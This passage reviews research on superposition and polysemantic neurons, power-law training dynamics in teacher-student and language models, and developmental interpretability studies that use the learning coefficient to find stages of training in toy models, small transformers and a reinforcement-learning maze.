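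A similar quadratic condition appears in the theory of sparse autoencoders, wide networks trained to split a model's hidden vectors into individual features. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that if such an autoencoder has at least c² neurons for c features, then with high probability each feature starts with a neuron of its own that is much more closely aligned with it than with any other feature. The proof relies on this initial advantage to show that the neuron goes on to learn its feature. It does not establish whether fewer neurons would also be enough.

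### Starting with negative biases

If chance at the start of training decides which features share a neuron, changing the initialization might change which ones do. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) tried this with a slightly larger model in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*. A fixed random matrix compresses 512 features into 64 numbers. The network passes these numbers through a layer of ReLU neurons and is trained to recover the original features. Each feature is active in 1 of 64 inputs, so an input has eight active features on average.

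The extra layer lets the number of neurons vary independently of the number of compressed dimensions. For each neuron, Jermyn and colleagues activated the features one at a time and summed the neuron's responses. They called the neuron monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of the total.

Models with 1,024 neurons reached the same loss at different learning rates, but those trained at higher rates had many more monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the other four had nearly monosemantic neurons. The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, while the most polysemantic ones had positive biases.

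Jermyn and colleagues then started training with biases of about −1. At that value no neuron responds to any input, so the gradient is zero and training can't begin. So they applied a small weight decay to the biases alone, which slowly raised them until neurons began to respond. They turned the decay off for the second half of training so that the models would end at minima of the ordinary loss. With this procedure, every learning rate produced a highly monosemantic model with a slightly lower loss.

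This seems to conflict with the sweep by Neubauer and Assis, where large negative biases ruined features, but the difference is that the decay reactivates silent neurons. The decay may also explain why neurons specialize. As a neuron's bias rises, the inputs that activate it first are those with the features it matches best, so it starts learning from these before others can affect it. In the toy model, however, the biases are on the outputs instead, and nobody seems to have tested whether decay would restore its dead features.

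In a second task, where the network had to compute the absolute values of features that could be positive or negative, a negative start worked only with a high learning rate or weaker weight decay. In the first task, even the most monosemantic models kept about 64 highly polysemantic neurons, roughly one for each compressed dimension. These neurons mainly adjusted the model's confidence in its output.

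Training length mattered when some features were much rarer than others. Jermyn and colleagues trained models on features whose frequencies fell as a power of their rank, and the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising long after the loss had levelled off. The rare features took a long time to learn but had little effect on the loss. A flat loss curve therefore does not show that the arrangement of features has stopped changing.

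When features were equally frequent, the number of monosemantic neurons changed little once the loss had levelled off. Jermyn and colleagues took this as weak evidence that the monosemantic and polysemantic solutions lie in separate basins, with no path of equal loss between them. If so, longer training would not turn one into the other.

### Other reasons why neurons look polysemantic

Later work on larger networks has added explanations that don't involve a shortage of dimensions, including architecture. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, examines the image classifier InceptionV1, a standard source of examples of polysemantic neurons. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. After architectural improvements of the kind now common in deep networks, 99% to 100% of them were, with the same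 model size and training data. Cammarata concludes that superposition was the wrong explanation for this network, but presents the broader claim about neural networks as a working hypothesis.

The way researchers measure polysemanticity in language models can also lead them to overestimate it. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that earlier studies did not check whether the inputs that activate a neuron share a word. For example, a neuron that responds to both river banks and savings banks may be responding to the word "bank". In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. Although single neurons often respond to several unrelated kinds of input, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

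## Learning in sequence or in parallel: training speed under superposition

Models usually learn rare features late, as in the linear phase of the toy model. In February 2026, Zixin Jessie Chen, Hao Chen, Yizhou Liu and Jeff Gore reported an apparent exception in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*. They sent the features through a fixed random embedding with fewer dimensions than features, and the network seemed to learn frequent and rare features in parallel. The loss fell roughly as 1/t, regardless of how unequal the feature frequencies were.

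### The teacher and the student

The experiment has a teacher, which is a fixed rule, and a student, which learns to imitate it. The teacher multiplies feature i by a channel weight i^(−q), so later features count for less when q is above zero. The student computes

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀBWx + b)

The columns of W are fixed random vectors of length 1. Training adjusts only the r × r matrix B and the bias b. If B is the identity matrix, the student is the toy model with random feature vectors.

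All experiments use c = 1,024. Feature i is active with probability p_i proportional to i^(−a), and its value when active is uniform on [0, 1]. The probabilities sum to 1, so an input has one active feature on average. For a = 1.1, the most frequent feature is active in about 18% of inputs and the rarest in about one in 11,400. The student trains by SGD, with new examples at every step, and its loss is half the squared error.

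A student without superposition serves as a comparison. It has r = c, W is the identity matrix, and there is no ReLU or bias.

### Without superposition, a front moves through the features

In the comparison model, each feature has its own diagonal entry s_i in B. If B starts near zero and one neglects inputs with several active features, gradient flow gives

ds_i/dt = λ_i (i^(−q) − s_i)

where λ_i = p_i/3 is the mean square of feature i. The solution is s_i = i^(−q) (1 − e^(−λ_i t)). Unlike the logistic growth of a feature vector in the toy model, each entry changes fastest at the start, because B appears only once in the output. B = 0 is not a saddle, and there is no initial plateau.

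The total loss is

L(t) = ½ Σ_i λ_i i^(−2q) e^(−2λ_i t)

and its power law follows in three steps.

1. A feature is mostly learned once λ_i t is around 1. Because λ_i is proportional to i^(−a), the front between learned and unlearned features advances as t^(1/a).
2. Nearly all the remaining loss comes from features beyond the front. Summing i^(−a−2q) from the front onwards gives a total proportional to the front's position raised to the power 1 − a − 2q, provided that a + 2q is greater than 1.
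3. Inserting t^(1/a) for the position gives L ∝ t^(−α), with α = (a + 2q − 1)/a.

When q = 0 and a = 1.1, α is 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, and halving the loss requires training for 2,048 times as long. If a is 2 instead, α is 1/2, and halving the loss requires training for four times as long. The loss falls faster when feature frequencies drop off more steeply because the features not yet learned contribute less to it.

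The team reports that exponents fitted to trained models without superposition match this formula. However, the derivation assumes infinitely many features, which is a poor approximation when a is close to 1. With a = 1.1, the features after the 1,024th in an infinite list would account for 47% of all activity. A model with 1,024 features doesn't have this tail, so its loss falls faster than the formula predicts. The table gives the slope of the loss curve on logarithmic axes, calculated from the 1,024-feature sum with q = 0. The front is at the feature whose own loss has fallen to 37% of its initial value.

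| Position of the front | Slope for a = 1.1 | Slope for a = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature 10 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Feature 100 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Feature 300 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Formula for an endless list | 0.09 | 0.50 |

For a = 1.1, the curve has no long stretch with a slope of 0.09. A fit can still return 0.09 if it adds a negative constant to the power law. The team's fitting formula includes a constant, which may be why the fits agreed with the theory. It also means that the main result, a more than tenfold increase in the exponent from 0.09 to 1, compares a finite model with an infinite one.

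### With superposition, the exponent is close to 1

The team then made r smaller than c, which forces the random vectors to overlap, and added the ReLU and the bias. They varied a from 1.1 to 2.0, q from 0 to 0.5 and r from 32 upwards. In the middle of training, the loss fell as t^(−α) with α close to 1 in every case. α was close to 1 even for a = 0.5, where the formula for sequential learning doesn't apply.

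The doubtful 0.09 is not the only evidence for the speed-up. With r = 512, the loss in mid-training dropped clearly below the theoretical curve for the model with all 1,024 dimensions. This advantage is temporary, because the narrower model's loss levels off above zero while the full-width model's loss keeps falling towards zero.

The final level depends on the width r. For a = 1.1 and q = 0, it fell as r^(−1.3) between r = 32 and r = 512. The team also looked for the best width at a fixed amount of computation, approximated as t × r², and found that it grew roughly as the 0.27 power of computation. This is close to the exponent of 0.30 from minimizing the sum of a 1/t term and an r^(−1.3) term at fixed computation.

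The fits for the exponent cover only about a factor of ten in time, from t = 1,000 to 10,000. Over a range this short, a sum of several exponential decays can look much like a power law, especially when the fit includes a free constant. Agreement across many settings makes coincidence unlikely, but it doesn't establish that the exponent is exactly 1.

### Does mixing explain the speed?

The team attributes this to the random embedding, which mixes frequent and rare features. Every hidden dimension receives some of each, so B can't learn the frequent ones separately, and all features improve at a similar rate. The superposed model has a moderate error on every feature. For a while, its total error is lower than that of the sequential model, which has almost no error on the features it has learned but the full error on the rest.

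The effect must come from the overlap between vectors, from the ReLU and bias, or from both, because mixing alone cannot cause it. If r = c and W is a random rotation, every hidden dimension carries a mixture of all the features, but a linear student learns them at the same rates as it would without mixing, because gradient descent on B does not depend on the choice of axes.

To study the overlap, the team analysed two extreme cases of a linear student. In one, groups of k features share the same vector. If the features have equal variance, the shared entry of B learns k² times as fast as a single feature would, or four times as fast for a pair. One factor of k comes from the features' combined variance and the other from the number of outputs that send back a gradient. But the shared vector doesn't show which feature in the group is active. With equal channel weights, the student's best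 response to an active feature of value x is therefore to output x/k for every member of the group, which leaves a fraction 1 − 1/k of the loss, or half for a pair.

In the other case, many random vectors point evenly in all directions. Replacing the matrices in the learning equation with their averages over random embeddings gives every direction the same strength, so B learns at a single rate, (c/r)² times the average variance of a feature.

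A single rate would explain why features learn together, but it would make the excess loss decay exponentially, with each tenfold drop taking the same amount of time, instead of following a 1/t law, where each tenfold drop takes ten times as long as the last. According to the paper, neither linear case accounts for the exponent, which appears only with the ReLU and bias, and its origin remains an open problem.

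The averaging step is also doubtful when frequencies are very unequal. For r = 512 and a = 1.1, the average strength per hidden direction is 1/(3 × 512), but in any particular embedding, the direction of the most frequent feature has a strength of at least p_1/3, about 92 times the average. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) describes the general result that data compressed by a linear random projection inherit the power-law spectrum of the original data. A linear student that receives its input through such an embedding therefore still learns some directions faster than others.

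Other work on fixed random embeddings with a trained linear readout also finds exponents that depend on the data. *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) studies a standard model of this kind with power-law inputs and targets. *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features* (2026) adds sparse features and derives separate exponents for model size and amount of data, along with a regime in which gradient descent fails to converge. Both models differ from the student above, which has a square matrix between two copies of the embedding, but they show that a random embedding does not by itself make scaling independent of the data.

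A 1/t law can also arise without superposition. Suppose each feature is less frequent than the one before it by a constant factor, so that p_i is proportional to e^(−κi). The front reaches feature i when e^(−κi) t is around 1, and the features beyond it contribute a loss proportional to e^(−κi), which is 1/t. The team checked this with κ = 0.5 and got a fitted exponent of 0.98. The law depends on the learning rates being spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. If the ReLU and bias produced a similar spread in the superposed student, that would explain its exponent, but nobody has shown that they do.

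### What the curves for single features measure

The main evidence for parallel learning is a plot of the loss at each output over time. Without superposition, the losses fall one after another, like a travelling wave, whereas with superposition they are close in value and fall together.

These curves have another possible explanation. The loss at output i includes both the failure to reconstruct feature i and the interference from all other features. Consider the case where r = 512, a = 1.1, q = 0 and B is near the identity. Two random unit vectors have an average squared inner product of 1/512, so before the ReLU and bias, interference adds about 1/(3 × 512), or 0.00065, to the mean square of every output. The rarest feature has a mean square of only 0.00003, so the loss at its output could be mostly interference from more frequent features. Because all outputs receive similar amounts of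 interference, their losses would fall together as training reduces it, whether or not the student had learned the rare features.

The total loss cannot settle this either. A student that perfectly reproduced the 512 more frequent features and ignored the other 512 would have a loss of about 0.011, and the reported mid-training losses are also on the order of 0.01.

In snapshots of B at t = 1,000, about the first 400 diagonal entries have been learned without superposition, while the whole matrix is filled with superposition. But B would be full even if the student had learned only one feature, because the matrix that responds only to feature 1 is proportional to W_1W_1ᵀ, and a random W_1 has no zero entries. A more direct test would be to activate one feature at a time and record how quickly that feature's output approaches the right value.

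Jermyn and colleagues' results suggest that such a test might not show parallel learning in every case. Their networks also received features through a fixed random matrix, but formed dedicated neurons for the rare features late in training. However, the two results are not directly comparable, because Jermyn and colleagues counted specialized neurons instead of measuring output errors.

### When the embedding is trained too

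A fixed W puts the student in superposition before training begins. Every feature, however rare, has a vector of length 1, and training cannot change its length or direction. The main experiment therefore tests learning within a given superposition, whereas the toy model has to form its own.

This removes most of the apparent conflict with one-at-a-time learning. In the linear phase of the toy model, power-law frequencies make the learning time of feature i roughly proportional to i^a. The number of learned features therefore grows as t^(1/a), just as in the model without superposition, until it stops at r. The toy model must first grow its feature vectors, whereas the student with a fixed embedding reads existing ones.

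The team ran one control with a trainable embedding. The encoder and decoder became separate matrices, each starting from random values, which raised the number of weights for r = 512 from about 260,000 to 1.3 million. For a = 1.1 and q = 0, the fitted exponents were 1.08, 0.99 and 0.99 at widths of 128, 256 and 512. The loss was only about 0.001 lower than with a fixed embedding. The exponent in this setting therefore doesn't come from freezing W. The control used only one value each of a and q, so it doesn't test whether the exponent remains independent of the data. It also doesn't show how superposition forms from small weights, since the team says the random starting embedding already provides the mixing.

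A trained W does not necessarily have a vector for every feature. The narrow models of Guo and colleagues left some features out, and such features cannot be learned in parallel with the others.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, controlled the degree of superposition by changing the optimizer's weight decay while training W on features with unequal frequencies. Ordinary decay left only the more frequent features with sizeable vectors. A reversed form pulled every vector towards length 1, which produced strong superposition. They then measured how the final loss depended on the width.

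With weak superposition, the final loss came from the features the model did not store. If the model stores the r most frequent features and a is above 1, the loss falls as r^(−(a−1)). This is the same tail sum as in the derivation above, with the width r replacing the moving front. With strong superposition, the loss fell roughly as 1/r for many frequency distributions, because the average squared overlap between vectors falls as 1/r, but the exponent depended on the data when frequencies fell steeply. These results support the idea that strong superposition makes scaling less sensitive to the data, but they don't support the 1/t law for training time because they describe only the end of training.

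An experiment could combine the two approaches by starting the toy model from small weights, using power-law frequencies, and tracking each feature's vector and response. If the model learned features in sequence early in training and in parallel later, each account would be right about a different stage.

### Language models follow a different exponent

The team suggests that superposition could speed up the training of large language models, which have far more features than dimensions. In their survey, Shi and colleagues say that this benefit has been tested only narrowly and that nobody has established a comparable speed-up in trained language models.

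Measurements of language models give a different exponent. In *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the part of the loss that still falls with training time in Pythia, a family of public models with saved checkpoints. This part decreased roughly as t^(−1/3), where t is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. Halving it requires t to grow eightfold, compared with twofold under a 1/t law.

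They attribute the exponent to softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. To give one word a probability close to 1, the model needs large differences between scores. Let β be the typical size of these differences. When the correct distribution is sharply peaked, the loss falls as 1/β, so its gradient falls as 1/β². Gradient flow then gives dβ/dt ∝ 1/β², so β grows as t^(1/3) and the loss falls as t^(−1/3), whether or not the data follow a power law.

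This does not refute the teacher-student model's result, because that model has no softmax and uses squared error. One part of a language model's loss could fall as 1/t and another as t^(−1/3). When t grows a thousandfold, the first part shrinks by a factor of 1,000 and the second by a factor of only 10, so the slower part would eventually make up most of the loss.

Two members of the team have since treated the 1/t result cautiously. In the position paper *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that current language models share an exponent of 1/3 for training time. When they left the exponent free in fits to four Pythia models, they obtained values between 0.31 and 0.37. They cite the teacher-student study only as preliminary evidence that other kinds of network may have other fixed exponents. They also note that language models early in training seem to follow smaller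 exponents, around 0.14 to 0.19, as a theory based on the statistics of language predicts.

A later paper, *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026), traces the bottleneck to a different part of the network, the attention heads, which select information from earlier words. It shows that any softmax that has to learn peaked distributions can cause the 1/3 law, even in the middle of a model. Late in Pythia's training, the attention heads' scores kept growing at about the predicted rate, while those of the final output layer did not. If this is right, the speed of late training in these models depends on how quickly attention can sharpen, and learning superposed features faster would do little to change the exponent.

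## From the toy model to developmental interpretability

Developmental interpretability is a research programme that studies how the internal structure of a neural network forms during training, whereas most interpretability research studies finished networks. It looks for the stages in which each part appears, using changes in the shape of the loss surface around the current weights. *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, the proposal that launched the programme in July 2023, used the toy model of Elhage and colleagues and the induction head as motivating examples. An induction head is a component of language models that continues repeated patterns, so after "A B … A" it predicts B.

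Safety is part of the motivation for developmental interpretability. *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, an essay by proponents, predicts that most of the risk from AI will come from sudden, undesired changes, including changes to a model's values or capabilities during training. Proponents want tools that detect such changes.

### What the toy model could and could not show

Chen and colleagues gave developmental interpretability a worked example. The stages of training in it are real, since most plateaus in the loss match a known arrangement of features, and changes in λ̂ can locate the stages without a list of the features. The estimate λ̂ also rose each time the loss fell, with one doubtful case, the step from the square to the pentagon.

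Larger networks may not develop in the same way. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a March 2024 essay by proponents of developmental interpretability, concedes that a language model does not move between isolated critical points. Its loss has no series of plateaus, and its gradient never comes close to zero, so the definition of λ fails almost everywhere along the path. The essay's working hypothesis is that the model is at a critical point for some part of the data, and that λ̂ responds to this.

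Proponents also expect transitions to be common in larger models but not visible in the loss curve. This makes the idea harder to refute, because a smooth loss curve no longer counts against it and the evidence has to come from the network's internals.

### Finding stages in two small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for such evidence in two transformers, networks whose attention heads move information between positions in a sequence. The first has about 3 million parameters and two layers of attention heads, with no other processing layers. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text. The second has about 50,000 parameters and sees examples of a linear rule, then predicts the answer for a new input. The rule changes from one sequence to the next, so the model must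 work it out from the examples, which is called in-context learning.

The researchers estimated λ at many checkpoints, smoothed the resulting curve and calculated its slope against the logarithm of training time. They placed a boundary wherever the slope was zero or reached a minimum close enough to zero. They then searched for changes in the model's behaviour and internal structure during each stage.

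| Stage | Ends at step | Change in loss | Change in λ̂ | What changed in the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LM1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | predicts from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | uses position, learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | heads that attend to the previous token start to form |
| LM4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | induction heads form |
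| LM5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | nothing significant found |
| LR1 | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | gives the best answer that ignores the examples |
| LR2 | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | learns from the examples |
| LR3 | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | gets worse on unusually large inputs, many scaling weights go to zero |
| LR4 | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | the same changes continue and spread to earlier layers |
| LR5 | 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | nothing significant found |

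The stages were repeatable. Hoogland and colleagues trained each model from five random seeds and found stages LM1 to LM4 in every language model run and all five stages, LR1 to LR5, in every linear regression run. In three of the language model runs, LM5 split in two.

The exact boundaries depend on choices in the method. At four of the eight, λ̂ moves in the same direction before and after, so the curve flattens without turning. Whether such a point counts as a boundary depends on the tolerance. Structure also doesn't always develop within a single stage. The heads that later form the induction circuit start to work together in LM2, before their attention patterns change.

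In LM3, LR3 and LR4, the loss and λ̂ both fell. If λ itself also fell, these stages probably have no Bayesian antecedent. Proponents call a rise in λ̂ a type A transition and associate it with new structure. They call a fall in λ̂ a type B transition and compare it to compression, in which the model discards unnecessary information.

Compression describes the regression model fairly well. Once many of its scaling weights are zero, the output no longer depends on many other parameters, which should lower λ. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall in λ. They have no such explanation for LM3 and describe a full theory of these stages as an open problem.

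It is also unclear how closely λ̂ measures λ in these models. In the language model it rose by about 58 in total, while half the number of parameters is about 1.5 million. A strong pull towards the starting weights may account for some of this gap. If the loss rises as κx²/2 in some direction, that direction should add ½ to λ, but with the pull it adds only

½ · nβκ / (nβκ + γ)

Hoogland and colleagues used nβ = 21.7 and γ = 100 for the language model, so a direction counts almost fully only if its curvature κ is well above 4.6. The estimate can therefore change when the curvature changes, even if λ stays the same. For the regression model, the corresponding value is only 0.2.

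However, curvature alone doesn't reproduce the stages. In the regression model, the trace and the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian revealed only one of the four boundaries. From about step 20,000, they fell while λ̂ was still rising. This is evidence that λ̂ adds information, but the steepest directions dominate both Hessian measures, so they reveal little about the many shallower directions.

The transformer study also uses the idea of stages, but it doesn't test how superposition forms. Hoogland and colleagues measured attention patterns and predictions, and did not track feature vectors or the interference between them.

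The March 2024 essay also describes essential dynamics, a way to find stages without using the loss surface. Researchers record the model's outputs on fixed inputs throughout training and plot their main directions of variation, which preserve about 70% of the variance. Sharp turning points in the path suggest stage boundaries. Random walks produce similar curves, so researchers count a turning point only if it appears at the same time in several projections.

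### Following single attention heads

A single λ̂ for the whole model can't show where in the model a change takes place. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) therefore let the sampler move only one head's weights. They could also replace the training data with another kind of text to measure how tightly that text constrains the head.

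In the same kind of two-layer language model, the curves for different heads started out similar and then diverged. Automatic clustering of the curves matched the types researchers had assigned by studying what each head does. In the second layer, heads with low values followed simple rules such as induction or bracket matching, while heads with high values had memorized many common token sequences.

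Wang and colleagues made a more specific prediction by changing the data. Two induction heads had almost the same λ̂ on ordinary text, but one had a higher λ̂ on computer code, so they predicted that this head specialized in patterns common in code. They then disabled each head in turn and looked at which of the model's predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher λ̂ on code, these predictions more often involved punctuation and special characters.

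Wang and colleagues also found a possible clue to LM3. Around that stage, first-layer heads that had memorized simple sequences began to lose them, while second-layer heads took on more complex ones. Later in training, a bracket-matching head in the second layer relied on first-layer heads to close nested brackets. This reorganization roughly coincides with the fall in λ̂, but they did not show that it causes the fall. They trust the order of their estimates more than the values.

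### Later toy experiments

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, asked whether a training example has different effects at different stages of training. They trained a two-layer linear network with 50 hidden units to list the properties of eight living things. The network learned to separate animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, and finally individual species. This is the stepwise learning seen in linear networks. It involves no superposition, because the 50 hidden units leave ample room for every pattern.

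The researchers measured influence by sampling weights around each checkpoint and checking whether the losses on two examples rose and fell together. Early in training, the dog example helped the network learn about the sparrow, because both are animals. Later, while the network was learning to tell mammals from birds, the dog example did harm, because moving the output for animals closer to "dog" also made the answer for the sparrow worse. Influence peaked when the network separated two groups.

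Retraining without one example gave similar curves, though the match looks slightly better than it should because Lee and colleagues displayed the sampler settings that agreed best with retraining. A stronger test removed examples only during short windows, and removal did the most damage in the window where the estimated influence had peaked.

Lee and colleagues had predicted the peaks from a posterior split between two regions. If the first region has a share π of the mass, switching between regions adds a term proportional to π(1 − π) to the covariance of two losses. This term is largest when the split is even. But their sampler stayed very close to each checkpoint, so it probably didn't sample two separate regions. They also derived the changing influence directly from the growth of the linear network's modes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that influence depends on the stage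 of training, but weak evidence for the Bayesian explanation.

In reinforcement learning, Elliott and colleagues tested their prediction with a simulated mouse looking for cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. In the main setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random position in the rest. The grid has only 14,520 possible states, so they could calculate exactly how far each policy fell short of the best one. They identified stages by comparing the network's policy with idealized policies, without using λ̂.

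| Stage | What the mouse does | Mean λ̂ | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | moves up or left with equal probability | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | heads for the corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

These averages come from 25 training runs. Elliott and colleagues chose the setting because it produced both transitions most often. In two of the twelve settings they tried, no run stopped at the middle stage. The samplers could also be biased towards low estimates for poor policies, as in the toy model, but the increase from 28 to 329 is large compared with the spread between runs.

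During the third stage, λ̂ gradually fell in every run, even though the policy hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues think the model was coming to represent the same policy in simpler ways. If so, λ̂ can be used to detect a change that isn't visible in behaviour. However, the falling curve alone doesn't show what is changing.

### Does the coefficient follow internal structure?

An informal set of tests from 2026 again used the toy model with two hidden dimensions. The tester looked for a jump from about 1.81 to 2.00 in effective rank, which measures how evenly the model uses its dimensions. Of 20 runs with identical settings, only about a quarter had a clear plateau followed by a jump, and about a fifth got stuck in a poor solution. When a clean jump occurred, λ̂ was consistently higher in the middle of the jump than at random points in the same run.

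Other results were less favourable. Features emerged around step 700, well before the jump, but λ̂ rose with the jump. The tester also compared four levels of sparsity. At a sparsity of 0.3, the model stored just two features and had no superposition, yet λ̂ drifted about three times as much over training as at 0.7. The tester concluded that drift in λ̂ is not a reliable sign of circuit formation, and that λ̂ is useful only alongside other measurements.

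The sparsity comparison is a good reason not to treat the size of a change in λ̂ as a measure of how much new structure formed. It doesn't show that λ̂ changed without any structure forming, since learning to store two features is also a structural change. Denser data also change the curvature of the loss, which can alter the estimate through the pull described above.

Effective rank is a limited standard of comparison too. One common version divides the square of the sum of the squared singular values by the sum of their fourth powers. Three vectors of length 1 pointing right, up and left then give 9/5, or 1.8, and adding a fourth pointing down, to complete the square, gives 2. A jump from 1.81 to 2.00 could therefore mean that a fourth corner has appeared. A regular pentagon also gives 2, so this measure would not show a step from four features to five.

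The low share of clean runs is expected, since most runs in Chen and colleagues' first experiment made no transition at all. A single well-chosen run is therefore weak evidence of how training usually proceeds.

Proponents had already limited their claims in some of these respects. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes, such as the start of in-context learning, to produce separate stages in λ̂. They use λ̂ to find periods worth studying and other measurements to interpret those periods. They also leave open whether changes in the loss surface cause changes in structure.

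The direction of change in λ̂ doesn't show what is forming either. *Measuring structure development in algorithmic transformers* reports that λ̂ falls as heads specialize. In the quadratic networks used to study grokking, *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins* (2026) finds that λ follows the emergence of generalization. Both results support a link between the learning coefficient and structure, but if λ̂ can rise or fall as structure develops, a change in it is weak evidence until someone finds the corresponding change inside the network.

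Interventions provide a stricter test. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) estimated how individual training tokens affect a model's internal structure, then changed the weight of those tokens in training. In a 3-million-parameter language model, giving more weight to tokens linked to the induction circuit made the circuit form sooner, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented it. One might expect this result even without a theory of λ, since many of those tokens belong to repeated patterns.

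Their second experiment tests the role of λ more directly. A transformer had to classify strings of brackets, and two rules fitted the training data perfectly. One rule checks that the brackets nest correctly, and the other only checks that there are as many opening as closing brackets, so the string "())(" fails the first and passes the second. When two rules fit the data equally well, the posterior should favour the one with the lower λ. To test this, Wang and Murfet changed the data to raise λ for one rule relative to the other, and the proportion of trained models using each rule shifted.

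This is better evidence than a coincidence between two curves, because the researchers used λ to choose the intervention. But new data also change the gradients that SGD follows, so the result doesn't isolate λ as the cause. Wang and Murfet assume that SGD finds the solutions favoured by the posterior, and they call this assumption a hypothesis.
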